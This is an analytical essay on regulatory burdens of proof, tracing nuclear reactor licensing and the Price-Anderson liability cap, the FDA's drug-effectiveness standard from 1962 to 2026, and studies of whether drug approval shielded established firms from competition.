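Fermi 1 began producing power in August 1966. Two months later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though the accident did not harm the public. Brooks had predicted this kind of surprise. The AEC's decision to let the plant run is only weak evidence that the investment influenced the agency, because PRDC had also had ten years to answer the advisory committee's questions.

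### Why a licensed industry got a cap on liability

The companies knew that a licence could make a catastrophe less likely but could not rule one out. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, more than they offered any other industry but possibly far less than the damage from a serious accident. Consolidated Edison said it would not load fuel at its Indian Point plant near New York until someone solved the insurance problem. An executive at General Electric, which made reactors, told Congress that without a government scheme the company would stop work on a plant already under construction in Illinois.

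Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The government would pay up to $500 million beyond the $60 million of private insurance, and nobody would be liable for more than the combined $560 million. Congress could vote more money after a disaster, but victims had no guarantee that it would. Walker and Wellock write that Senator Clinton Anderson, who did not want to give the industry a "blank check", chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident.

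Shavell argues that lawsuits are too weak a threat to firms that could not pay for all the harm they might cause, which helps explain why reactors needed a licence. But the threat of lawsuits was also strong enough to stop companies from building reactors at all, so the government capped their liability. Congress added a statement to the 1954 Act that the cap was meant both to protect the public and to encourage the industry.

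Under the cap, victims had access to a much larger fund than private insurance alone would have provided. But a company had no more to lose in court from a $5 billion accident than from a $560 million one, so preventing the largest accidents depended more heavily on licensing. The 1957 law also strengthened licensing. Anderson, angry about the Fermi 1 permit, attached the requirements for public hearings and published advisory reports to the insurance bill. The AEC disliked the requirements but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

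### Promoter and regulator

Unlike the FDA, which had no duty to help drug companies grow, the AEC had a statutory duty to encourage nuclear power as well as to regulate its safety. One commissioner, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC offered companies research subsidies and a seven-year waiver of charges for using government-owned fuel. Democrats in Congress still thought progress was too slow, and in 1956 they narrowly failed to pass a bill that would have made the AEC build six plants itself.

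These years therefore offer little support for the moat claim. The regulator was trying to attract companies, which were hesitant mainly because reactors cost more than coal or oil plants. By 1962 the country had only 14 power reactors running or under construction, none of them commercially competitive.

The AEC's two duties posed a more serious problem for safety. Walker and Wellock argue that officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors. They do not accuse the AEC of ignoring safety, but they argue that this gradually damaged public confidence in the agency as a regulator. After the Fermi 1 dispute, congressional staff considered giving the two duties to separate agencies but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that an agency that only regulated could recruit enough qualified people.

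Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The AEC's work on developing nuclear energy went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, whose functions later passed to the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, including the two-step procedure, and had no duty to promote the industry it regulated.

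## 1962 to 2026: how well the drug standard has lasted

The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs already on sale, which were the first serious test of placing the burden of proof on the maker. When the two-year grace period for these drugs' existing claims ended in 1964, the FDA had far too few staff to review the thousands of drugs it had cleared on safety alone.

### Reviewing 4,000 old drugs

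In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to judge the old drugs. For the Academy's Drug Efficacy Study, thirty panels of outside experts reviewed the makers' evidence and rated each claim on a scale from "effective" to "ineffective". According to the Supreme Court's opinion in the Lutrexin case, the panels rated about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs. They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence and that only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed.

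The ratings had no legal force until the FDA acted on them through the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation, a second stage that took far longer than the first. Makers of drugs with middling ratings got six or twelve months to produce better studies. In 1972, after the American Public Health Association sued over the delay, a federal judge gave the FDA four years to finish, but the work took longer. By 1984, 22 years after the law passed, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 (about 31%) ineffective, and had still not decided on the other 167. A much smaller share of products than of claims failed, partly because a drug that lost several claims could stay on sale if another was upheld.

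These older drugs stayed on the market while the FDA deliberated, unlike new drugs, which couldn't be sold until the agency approved them. The maker of a useless old drug therefore kept earning money from it for as long as the argument lasted, even though the maker bore the burden of proof.

Upjohn's drug Panalba combined two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin, in one capsule, and brought in about $18 million a year. The Academy's experts saw no evidence that the combination worked better than tetracycline alone, and novobiocin could damage the liver and blood. FDA inspectors then found studies in Upjohn's own files, nearly a decade old, that also counted against the combination. Upjohn demanded a hearing before the drug came off the market and won a temporary court order. It argued that doctors had prescribed Panalba widely and successfully for years. In *Upjohn Co. v. Finch* (1970),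 a federal appeals court held that commercial success and acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence on their own, and the company had to stop selling the drug.

Drug makers also sued over the FDA's rules on what counted as an "adequate and well-controlled" study. The agency lost the first lawsuit because it had not asked for public comment before issuing the rules. It reissued them in 1970 and won the next lawsuit.

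The remaining question was whether every company could insist on a hearing. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, which made Lutrexin, a drug for preventing premature labour, took it to the Supreme Court. Justice Douglas, who had dissented in the Fermi 1 case, wrote the opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). He held that the FDA could refuse a hearing if a company had not submitted studies that appeared to meet the rules. Otherwise, he said, the FDA would have to hold many pointless hearings and could never clear the market of ineffective drugs. He also rejected testimonials, calling doctors' impressions "treacherous" however fervently they held them. Hynson had submitted enough to deserve a hearing, so it won that part of the case, but the FDA could now refuse hearings to companies that had nothing better than testimonials.

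### Deadlines and surrogate endpoints

In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviews and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six.

User fees changed neither the burden of proof nor the default. If the FDA misses a goal, the drug stays off the market. But the fees did change the pressure on reviewers. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed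 the data, and withdrawals are rare enough that a few drugs can change the estimate a lot.

The fees also expire every five years, so the FDA regularly has to negotiate new goals with the industry that pays them. The current programme ends on 30 September 2027, and the FDA must send Congress its recommendations for the next one by 15 January 2027. Without a renewal, the FDA would lose the money for much of its review staff.

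The FDA created accelerated approval by regulation in December 1992, changing what a company had to prove. Normally a company shows that its drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer, or that it improves a laboratory measure already known to predict such a benefit. Accelerated approval requires only an effect on a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, according to FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019). Tumour shrinkage, for example, can stand in for longer survival. The company must run trials after approval to verify the benefit.

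Under accelerated approval, a company still bears the burden of proof before its first sale, but it meets a weaker standard and can supply the remaining evidence later. Once sales begin, the drug stays on the market by default while that evidence is missing. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, got accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019, a trial in about 1,700 women found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company contested this and kept Makena on sale until the approval ended in April 2023, much as Upjohn had kept Panalba on sale by contesting its removal.

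*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 cancer uses for more than five years after accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials showed a benefit in survival or quality of life for 20 of them (43%), but the FDA converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. So the FDA sometimes accepted a surrogate measure even at the second, supposedly full test. In 2022, Congress tightened the system by letting the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval.

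The FDA now relies on surrogate endpoints well beyond the accelerated route. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a JAMA study that found that most adult cancer approvals over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints. Unlike accelerated approval, regular approval doesn't oblige a company to run a confirmatory trial. Counting only accelerated approvals would therefore understate how far the evidence has moved away from direct benefit to patients.

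### Supplements leave the system

The biggest retreat from placing the burden of proof on makers concerned dietary supplements, which most people don't think of as drugs. Before 1994 the FDA had tried to regulate many ingredients in vitamins, herbal pills and similar products as food additives, whose makers must prove them safe before sale. Some courts had resisted. Supplement makers and their customers campaigned for protection, and Congress passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994.

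The Act made supplements a category of food and exempted their ingredients from the additive rules. A maker can sell a supplement without proving that it is safe or effective. If the FDA thinks a supplement is dangerous, the government bears the burden of proof in court "on each element" of its case. The maker must usually notify the FDA 75 days before selling a supplement with an ingredient that was not on the American market before October 1994, and must include safety information. The maker may claim that a product supports the body's normal functions if the label adds that the FDA has not evaluated the claim, but a claim to treat a disease still makes the product a drug under the law.

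Ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight, shows the effect of the change. The FDA proposed restrictions in 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes, but could not ban it until 2004. Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2006. Under the drug rules, the maker would have needed good evidence of safety before selling it. In 2019, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the supplement market had grown from about 4,000 products in 1994 to at least 50,000.

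Congress took a whole class of products away from the regulator and reversed the burden of proof without changing the 1962 drug text. This is strong evidence against the claim, in its simplest form, that the drug standard has lasted.

### From two trials to one

For prescription drugs, the main dispute has been about how much evidence counts as "substantial". The 1962 law called for "investigations", in the plural, and the FDA generally read it as requiring at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, each convincing on its own. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if the agency judged them sufficient. Confirmatory evidence might be a trial of the same drug in a related disease, or strong laboratory evidence of how the drug works.

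The statistical reason for a second trial is that a useless drug is much less likely to pass two trials by luck than one. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in a single trial. Its chance of looking effective in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%. Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* gives these chances as 250 in 10,000 and six in 10,000.

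The number of useless drugs that reach patients also depends on how many of the candidates are useless. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. After one trial, 90 working drugs pass and so do about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so a fifth of the approved drugs don't work. A second trial leaves 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless drug, so it keeps out about 22 useless drugs but also nine that work. If half of the candidates worked, the second trial would keep out only about 12 useless drugs, along with 45 that work.

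One trial is therefore a much safer basis for approval when scientists already have good reason to expect the drug to work, and confirmatory evidence is supposed to provide that reason. But the calculation covers only errors due to chance, and two trials that share a design flaw can both be wrong because of it.

The FDA had been moving towards accepting one main trial long before it announced a new policy in 2026. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) compared 124 approvals from 1995 to 1997 with 106 from 2015 to 2017. The share supported by at least two main trials fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, but the median number of patients barely changed, going from 774 to 816.

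Downing and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents*, examined 188 drugs approved from 2005 to 2012. About 37% of the approved uses rested on a single main trial, and 45% rested only on trials with surrogate endpoints. The consultancy AgencyIQ found that 66% of the new drugs approved in 2024 rested on one trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. The counts indicate that reliance on single trials has grown, but the exact size of the change is uncertain because Downing's team counted uses and AgencyIQ counted drugs.

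*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) covers every novel drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and catalogues 6,763 studies linked to them. The number of supporting studies per drug fell over the period, and from 2017 the most common number was one. Kaplan set out to compare approvals before and after the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act can't explain much of a change that began in 2017, because it became law in December 2016, when companies had already finished most of the trials for the next year's approvals.

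The Cures Act changed less than its critics feared. It required the FDA to set up a programme for using "real-world evidence", such as medical records and insurance claims, to support new uses of drugs it had already approved. It also let the FDA rely on a company's summaries instead of the full data for some of those new uses. Congress specified that the real-world evidence provisions did not alter the substantial-evidence standard. A reviewer might still accept weaker data under the same wording, but a company had no right to demand that.

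The Right to Try Act of 2018 created an exception to approval for patients with a life-threatening disease who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. They may take an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission if the drug has completed the first phase of human testing and the company agrees to supply it. Few patients needed the new law, because the FDA already allowed about 99% of requests under its older programme for such cases, according to a 2017 report by the Government Accountability Office. Companies still have a strong reason to seek approval, because they can't sell the drug to the general public under the exception.

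### One trial as the default

On 18 February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's "default position". They argued that drug research had become more precise and that other evidence could now replace a second trial. They also pointed out that a bad control group or a dubious endpoint can make results misleading no matter how many trials a company runs. They estimated that a single main trial costs $30 million to $150 million, so they expected the change to bring more drugs into development.

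Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, supported dropping the two-study requirement. In The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026), she said the change would mainly affect drugs for common diseases, since the agency already approved cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial. Common diseases have plenty of patients, so second trials are easiest to run for those drugs. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace in *It’s Official* (2026) that he had worked on drugs that did very well in the first study but less well in the second.

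Grossman also objected that the change moved the burden of justifying the number of studies from the company to the FDA. He told BioSpace that the old rule was two studies unless the company had a reasonable argument for one, and the new rule was one study unless the FDA told the company it needed a second. In meetings about trial plans, a reviewer who wants a second trial now has to explain why, possibly to superiors who have said in public that one is enough.

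The formal policy came in June 2026, as a draft. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) puts one trial plus confirmatory evidence first and more than one trial second, reversing the order of the 2019 draft. It describes two ways to succeed with a single trial:

- *An adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence.* The FDA generally expects this evidence to come from related controlled trials, such as earlier trials of the same drug in a closely related disease.
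- *A "highly persuasive" trial with early-phase evidence.* The trial should normally measure something that matters directly to patients, such as death or irreversible illness, and show a convincing effect that holds up across important groups of patients. Early laboratory and human studies may then be enough to confirm it.

The FDA also warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too loose for a single trial of a drug that scientists had little reason to expect to work. And it may recommend a second trial if, for example, the first left out age groups that would use the drug. So a company with one ordinary trial and little other supporting evidence would still not meet the standard.

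Lawyers disagree about whether the draft adopts the one-trial default that Makary announced. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets the draft as making one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) says that the draft does not explicitly endorse a one-trial default and that individual review divisions will probably keep much of their discretion. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the draft could shift the burden to the FDA to justify requiring a second trial.

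That last burden is different from the one in the statute, which still requires a company to provide substantial evidence. A single trial meets that requirement only if the FDA determines that it is sufficient. The draft weakens the presumption about how much evidence is enough, which is part of the standard of proof. The company can therefore keep the same burden while the FDA requires less and less evidence to meet it.

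The policy's future is unclear. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Prasad has also left. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wrote that the FDA's policies were the ones in its guidance database, and that an earlier journal article by the two men had not communicated FDA policy. The same reasoning seems to apply to the one-trial article, though he was not referring to it. The FDA took comments on the draft until 22 September 2026. The document does not bind the agency, and would replace the 1998 guidance only once the FDA makes it final.

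### Whether the FDA still says no

The FDA's refusals for lack of evidence are a better test of the burden of proof than the number of trials is. Sacks and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs*, examined 302 first applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half on the first attempt, and 80 were still unapproved by the end of the study. Among the 151 that failed at first, common problems included uncertainty about the right dose and endpoints that did not reflect a meaningful benefit. In 17 cases the results were inconsistent between trials or study sites. Some of these inconsistencies would have been harder to notice with only one trial.

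Companies had spent years and large sums preparing these applications, so the refusals are good evidence that the burden was still real half a century after the 1962 law. They are weaker evidence about the present. In February 2026, the month of the one-trial announcement, Prasad's division refused even to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because the company had compared it with a vaccine that was not the best available. According to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, the FDA reversed itself a week later, after Moderna agreed to run another study in older adults once the vaccine was on sale. The FDA thus agreed to wait for the better evidence it had wanted, as it does with accelerated approval.

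Outsiders may find it harder to follow such decisions in future. The FDA had begun publishing its complete response letters, in which it tells companies why it won't approve a drug in its present form. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that it seemed to have stopped. Liu also reported that the FDA had quietly shelved one loosening of its process, Makary's programme of very fast reviews for drugs that served national priorities.

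### Why the burden survived for drugs

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, offers the best-known explanation in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's power comes largely from its reputation among groups including doctors, scientists, Congress, patients and drug companies. Kelsey's handling of thalidomide gave the agency a reputation for protecting the public, which made it politically risky to attack. Companies deferred to it because they would need its approval again, and researchers adopted its idea of a proper trial. The FDA could then shape experiments long before anyone applied for approval, often without issuing an order.

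The theory can also explain why standards fell first for certain diseases. An agency that worries about its reputation fears being blamed for approving a dangerous drug, but also for delaying a drug when the patients are organised and visible. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and the agency introduced accelerated approval four years later. People with less visible diseases could not put comparable pressure on the agency to move faster.

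Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, points to the industry's own interest in approval. Patients and doctors can't easily tell a good drug from a bad one, so without a trusted test they would pay less for all drugs, and companies would have less reason to develop good ones. FDA approval certifies the drugs that pass and so raises their value. On this account, companies will fight over delays and over their own failed products, as Upjohn did, but will not try very hard to abolish approval. Their willingness to pay user fees fits this account, since the fees bought faster reviews from an agency whose approval they valued.

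Supplements are a useful case for comparing Carpenter's theory with Katz's. The FDA's reputation was high among doctors in 1994, yet the agency still lost authority over products whose users wanted them left alone. Katz's explanation fits this case better. Many supplement makers could not have passed a test of effectiveness, so they would have lost far more from certification than they gained. But Carpenter's theory doesn't require every audience to admire the FDA, and supplement buyers plainly did not.

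The burden of proof has lasted better than the standard of proof, probably because the law made it much harder to change, whatever the FDA's reputation. Neither of the explanations above gives this enough weight. Since 1962, a company that wanted to end the burden for prescription drugs has needed a new act of Congress, while the FDA could keep it in place by doing nothing. The agency could lower the standard on its own, one application at a time.

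The FDA's leadership turnover may help distinguish between these explanations. On 30 November 2026 the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, making her the third person to lead the agency that year. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) quotes some analysts who expect no permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends. If the FDA's power depends mainly on its reputation, companies should challenge its demands for evidence more often. If it depends mainly on the default, they will keep submitting their trials because they still can't sell a drug without approval.

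## 1973 to 2026: did drug approval protect established firms?

Kefauver wanted more competition among drug companies, but economists had a general reason to suspect that the 1962 law would reduce it. Marc Law, an economist at the University of Vermont, summarises an argument common since George Stigler's work of 1971, that industries seek regulation because it can keep out new firms and products. Economists call this regulatory capture. The drug industry fought much of Kefauver's bill, so the law probably did not originate in capture, but a law can still protect companies that opposed it.

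### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) was the first famous attempt to measure the law's costs. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active formula that nobody had sold before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many new chemical entities would have appeared without the law, Peltzman modelled companies' demand for new drugs. In the model, companies want more drug formulas when they expect to sell more medicine, and they base that expectation on recent prescriptions and spending on doctors. Each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between the number of formulas they want and the number they have. Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, then used later figures to predict about 41 new entities a year after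 1962. He blamed the law for the entire shortfall of about 25 a year.

Fewer new drugs could still benefit patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, doctors would have stopped prescribing the new drugs as they learned what the drugs really did. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had on average 8.3% of the prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after introduction. He concluded that doctors had wasted very little on useless drugs.

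He then estimated the consumer surplus, or how much more buyers would have paid for the new drugs than they did pay. One year's new drugs produced a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million after it. He treated the $42 million difference as a permanent annual loss and discounted it at 10%, which gives 42 / 0.10 = $420 million for each year's missing drugs. After allowing for the waste avoided and for weaker price competition, he compared the law to a tax of 5 to 10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

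Peltzman called the law an effective barrier to entry but doubted that it worked as a disguised cartel. The law had not hurt drug companies as a group, but he found no gain to them that offset consumers' losses.

### How much of the decline came from the law

The number of new entities had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. The later average of 16.1 is 61% below the 1951 to 1962 average, but only 40% below 27. Peltzman replied that market conditions explained nearly all of the earlier fall and that his model predicted a recovery without the new law. No recovery happened, and nobody can check whether one would have happened without the law. The model had four estimated coefficients and 15 years of data.

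Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman's model ignored everything that affects the supply of new drugs. Companies might have been running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers, and better safety tests were raising costs whether or not the FDA asked for them. Peltzman's method would attribute any resulting drop in new drugs to the law.

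Grabowski and his co-authors therefore used Britain as a comparison. Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963, but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. For each country, they counted the new entities that its own laboratories had discovered and introduced, then divided that count by research spending about five years earlier.

| New entities per $1 million of research (1963 dollars) | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | 1970–74 |
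|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the causes of the British decline affected both countries equally, they explain a threefold fall in the United States, leaving a further factor of about two attributable to the 1962 law. In more detailed regressions, the law multiplied the cost of a new chemical entity by between 1.8 and 2.3. In the early 1970s, when Britain began requiring proof of effectiveness, productivity fell by more than half there and by about a quarter in the United States.

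The British baseline covers only two years before the American law. British companies also developed drugs with American buyers in mind, so the law may have lowered British productivity too, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. Even so, comparing against an actual country is more reliable than comparing against a projection, and it is more believable that the law doubled costs than that it caused the whole decline.

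### Whether the missing drugs were useful

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues replied that experts had no agreed list of important drugs, and that most academic lists showed a decline. New entities' share of the market also shrank. Those introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20% of drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those introduced from 1967 to 1971.

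Some of the gaps were in treatments for serious diseases. According to *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain from 1963 to 1973 while the FDA approved none. It approved only two drugs for irregular heart rhythms between 1962 and 1975, both after long delays.

Peltzman also checked his results against expert judgment. Hospitals, where committees often choose the drugs, were slow to buy the new chemical entities introduced from 1960 to 1962. After a year, these drugs made up 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories, compared with 14.0% elsewhere. After four years the hospital figure had risen to 11.8%, so these cautious buyers had largely accepted the new drugs.

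The American Medical Association's drug evaluations fit Peltzman's argument less well. Using them, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 as ineffective or unproven, but only 2 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. That is roughly what one would expect if the law worked, although the numbers are small enough that luck could plausibly explain the drop.

Peltzman's estimate also left out most of the products that Kefauver had complained about. Before the law, nearly 300 new drugs a year had reached the market in addition to new entities, and about 80% of them were combinations of old ingredients. His low figure for waste assumes that steady sales show doctors have discovered a drug's true value. They are poor proof of that, because Panalba, one of these combinations, sold well for years before the experts rejected it. He also excluded drug safety from this calculation. His finding that fewer drugs appeared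 is much more secure than his finding that patients were worse off.

### Which companies lost

A general fall in new drugs supports the moat claim only if it hurt newcomers more than established firms. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that 51 companies introduced at least one new entity from 1957 to 1961, but only 23 did so from 1967 to 1971. Much of that fall reflects the drop in the number of new drugs, from 233 to 76. The four largest companies' share of new entities, weighted by the drugs' early sales, is more informative, and it rose from 24% to 48.7%. But by 1971 this had not increased the same four companies' share of all drug sales, which stayed at about 26%.

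Large companies could limit the burden of FDA review by testing and selling drugs abroad first. In 1960 to 1962, two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs that reached Britain had gone on sale in the United States first. By 1972 to 1974 the figure was below 30%. A multinational company could earn money from a drug in Britain while the FDA was still reviewing it. It could also screen drugs in foreign trials and repeat only the promising trials in America, since the FDA had generally refused foreign data. A small American company needed a foreign partner to do either.

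Lacy Glenn Thomas, who had worked on the British comparison, later used Britain again to separate the effects on large and small companies. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) found "devastating reductions" in research productivity at the smaller American firms. Productivity at the largest firms fell only moderately, and they apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales by more than enough to compensate. This is the strongest evidence for the moat claim in the history of drug approval. It is also compatible with Peltzman's doubts about a cartel, because the largest firms could have gained while the industry as a whole did not.

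Medical devices provide a newer test, because the FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a less strict class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers compared devices that moved from the strictest class to the middle one with similar devices that did not. Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140 to 315%, with the largest increases among smaller, less experienced firms. Moving from the middle class to the lightest had only a modest effect, which suggests most of the barrier was in the strictest class. The FDA presumably chose devices it had come to regard as safer, so the same relaxation for untested drugs might produce more harm.

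### Why the first drug gets through faster

A regulator can also protect early entrants without meaning to. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and eventually approved by the FDA. The later a drug entered the market for a disease, the longer the FDA took to approve it. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry added 3.6 months to its approval time. Because the measure is logarithmic, moving from first to second adds as much time as moving from fifth to tenth.

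The explanation starts with a disease that has no approved drug. Patients and doctors press the FDA to approve one, and every month of review delays treatment for people who might benefit. Another month of review may reveal a problem, but its value falls as the reviewers learn more.

Suppose the first month of review has a benefit of 12, the second 11, the third 10 and so on, and each month of delay has a drawback of 8. The FDA reviews the first drug for four months, because the benefit of a fifth would only equal the drawback. Patients now have a treatment, so they put less pressure on the FDA to approve a second. If the drawback of delay falls to 3 a month, the FDA reviews the second drug for nine months. Even if the second drug is better than the first, so that the drawback is 5, the review lasts seven months.

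The first company thus gets extra time without a rival, although nobody at the FDA set out to favour it. Carpenter and colleagues found that the pattern depended on characteristics of the disease, not of the company, which counts against regulatory capture. The pattern appeared to grow stronger after the 1962 law, and the user fees of 1992 did not change it. Their sample excludes drugs that were never approved, so we cannot tell from it whether the FDA also rejected later drugs more often.

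Early entrant protection favours the first company to enter a market, which may be a start-up. Large companies have still tended to receive faster approvals. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, an analysis of 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, attributes this mainly to early entry and to the FDA's familiarity with companies that have applied many times. Familiarity comes closer to protecting established firms specifically, because a new company has no submission history and the quickest way to get one is to merge with a company that has one.

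A firm's size can affect regulatory errors as well as delays. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, presents a model in which larger firms can run experiments more cheaply. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve a bad product from a large firm and to reject a good one from a small firm. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. Shorter tests therefore don't always help newcomers, even though they cost them less.

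### Copies that reuse the original proof

Until 1984, the burden of proof could protect a drug's maker even after the drug's patent expired. A company that wanted to copy a drug approved after 1962 generally had to prove safety and effectiveness again, unless published studies had already proved both. A House committee reported in 1984 that about 150 such drugs had lost their patents but had no generic version.

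The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let generic makers rely on the original company's evidence that a drug is safe and effective. A generic maker has to show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form, and that the body absorbs it in the same way. A small study in healthy volunteers is usually enough to show the same absorption. In return, the original companies could recover up to five years of patent life lost to testing and review. For a new chemical entity, they also generally got five years before anyone could apply to sell a copy based on their data.

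Generics filled 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 and 43% in 1996, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1998). They now fill about 90% but account for only about an eighth of drug spending. The Act contributed to this growth, as did pressure from insurers and changes in state law that let pharmacists substitute generics.

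Generic makers still need the FDA's approval to sell their drugs. Congress removed the requirement to repeat the original maker's proof, which had kept copies out, but didn't lower the standard for original drugs. *Peltzman Revisited* found significantly more entry and lower consumer prices after a 2017 law further reduced the barriers for generics. Its model implies that easier copying discourages some innovation, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose from the reduced innovation.

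Congress took longer to allow copies of biologics, which are drugs made from living cells. Morgan's *Regulation of Innovation Under Follow-On Biologics Legislation* describes the argument over how long the original maker should have exclusive use of its data. Congress settled on 12 years in 2010. Data exclusivity deliberately uses the burden of proof to protect the original maker from competition for a fixed time. Until that time ends, a rival can enter only by paying for its own full set of trials.

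### What a new drug costs

The maker of a wholly new drug must supply all the proof itself, and economists disagree widely about how much that costs. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) is based on confidential records from ten companies. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) relies on public financial filings. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane, Schwam and colleagues, 2025) uses the size and design of companies' trials.

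| Study | Drugs | Direct spending per drug | With failures and the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106 | Not comparable | Mean $2.6 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63 | Not comparable | Median $985 million, mean $1.3 billion |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | 38 | Median $150 million, mean $369 million | Median $708 million, mean $1.3 billion |

Most drug candidates fail, and the higher figures spread the cost of the failures over the successes. They also include the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the years of development. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a successful drug at $173 million before either adjustment, $516 million with failures included, and $879 million with the cost of capital added as well.

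The samples also differ. The ten companies that shared their records with DiMasi's team were mostly large, while public filings are most useful for smaller companies with few products. Means are higher than medians because a few drugs cost far more than the rest.

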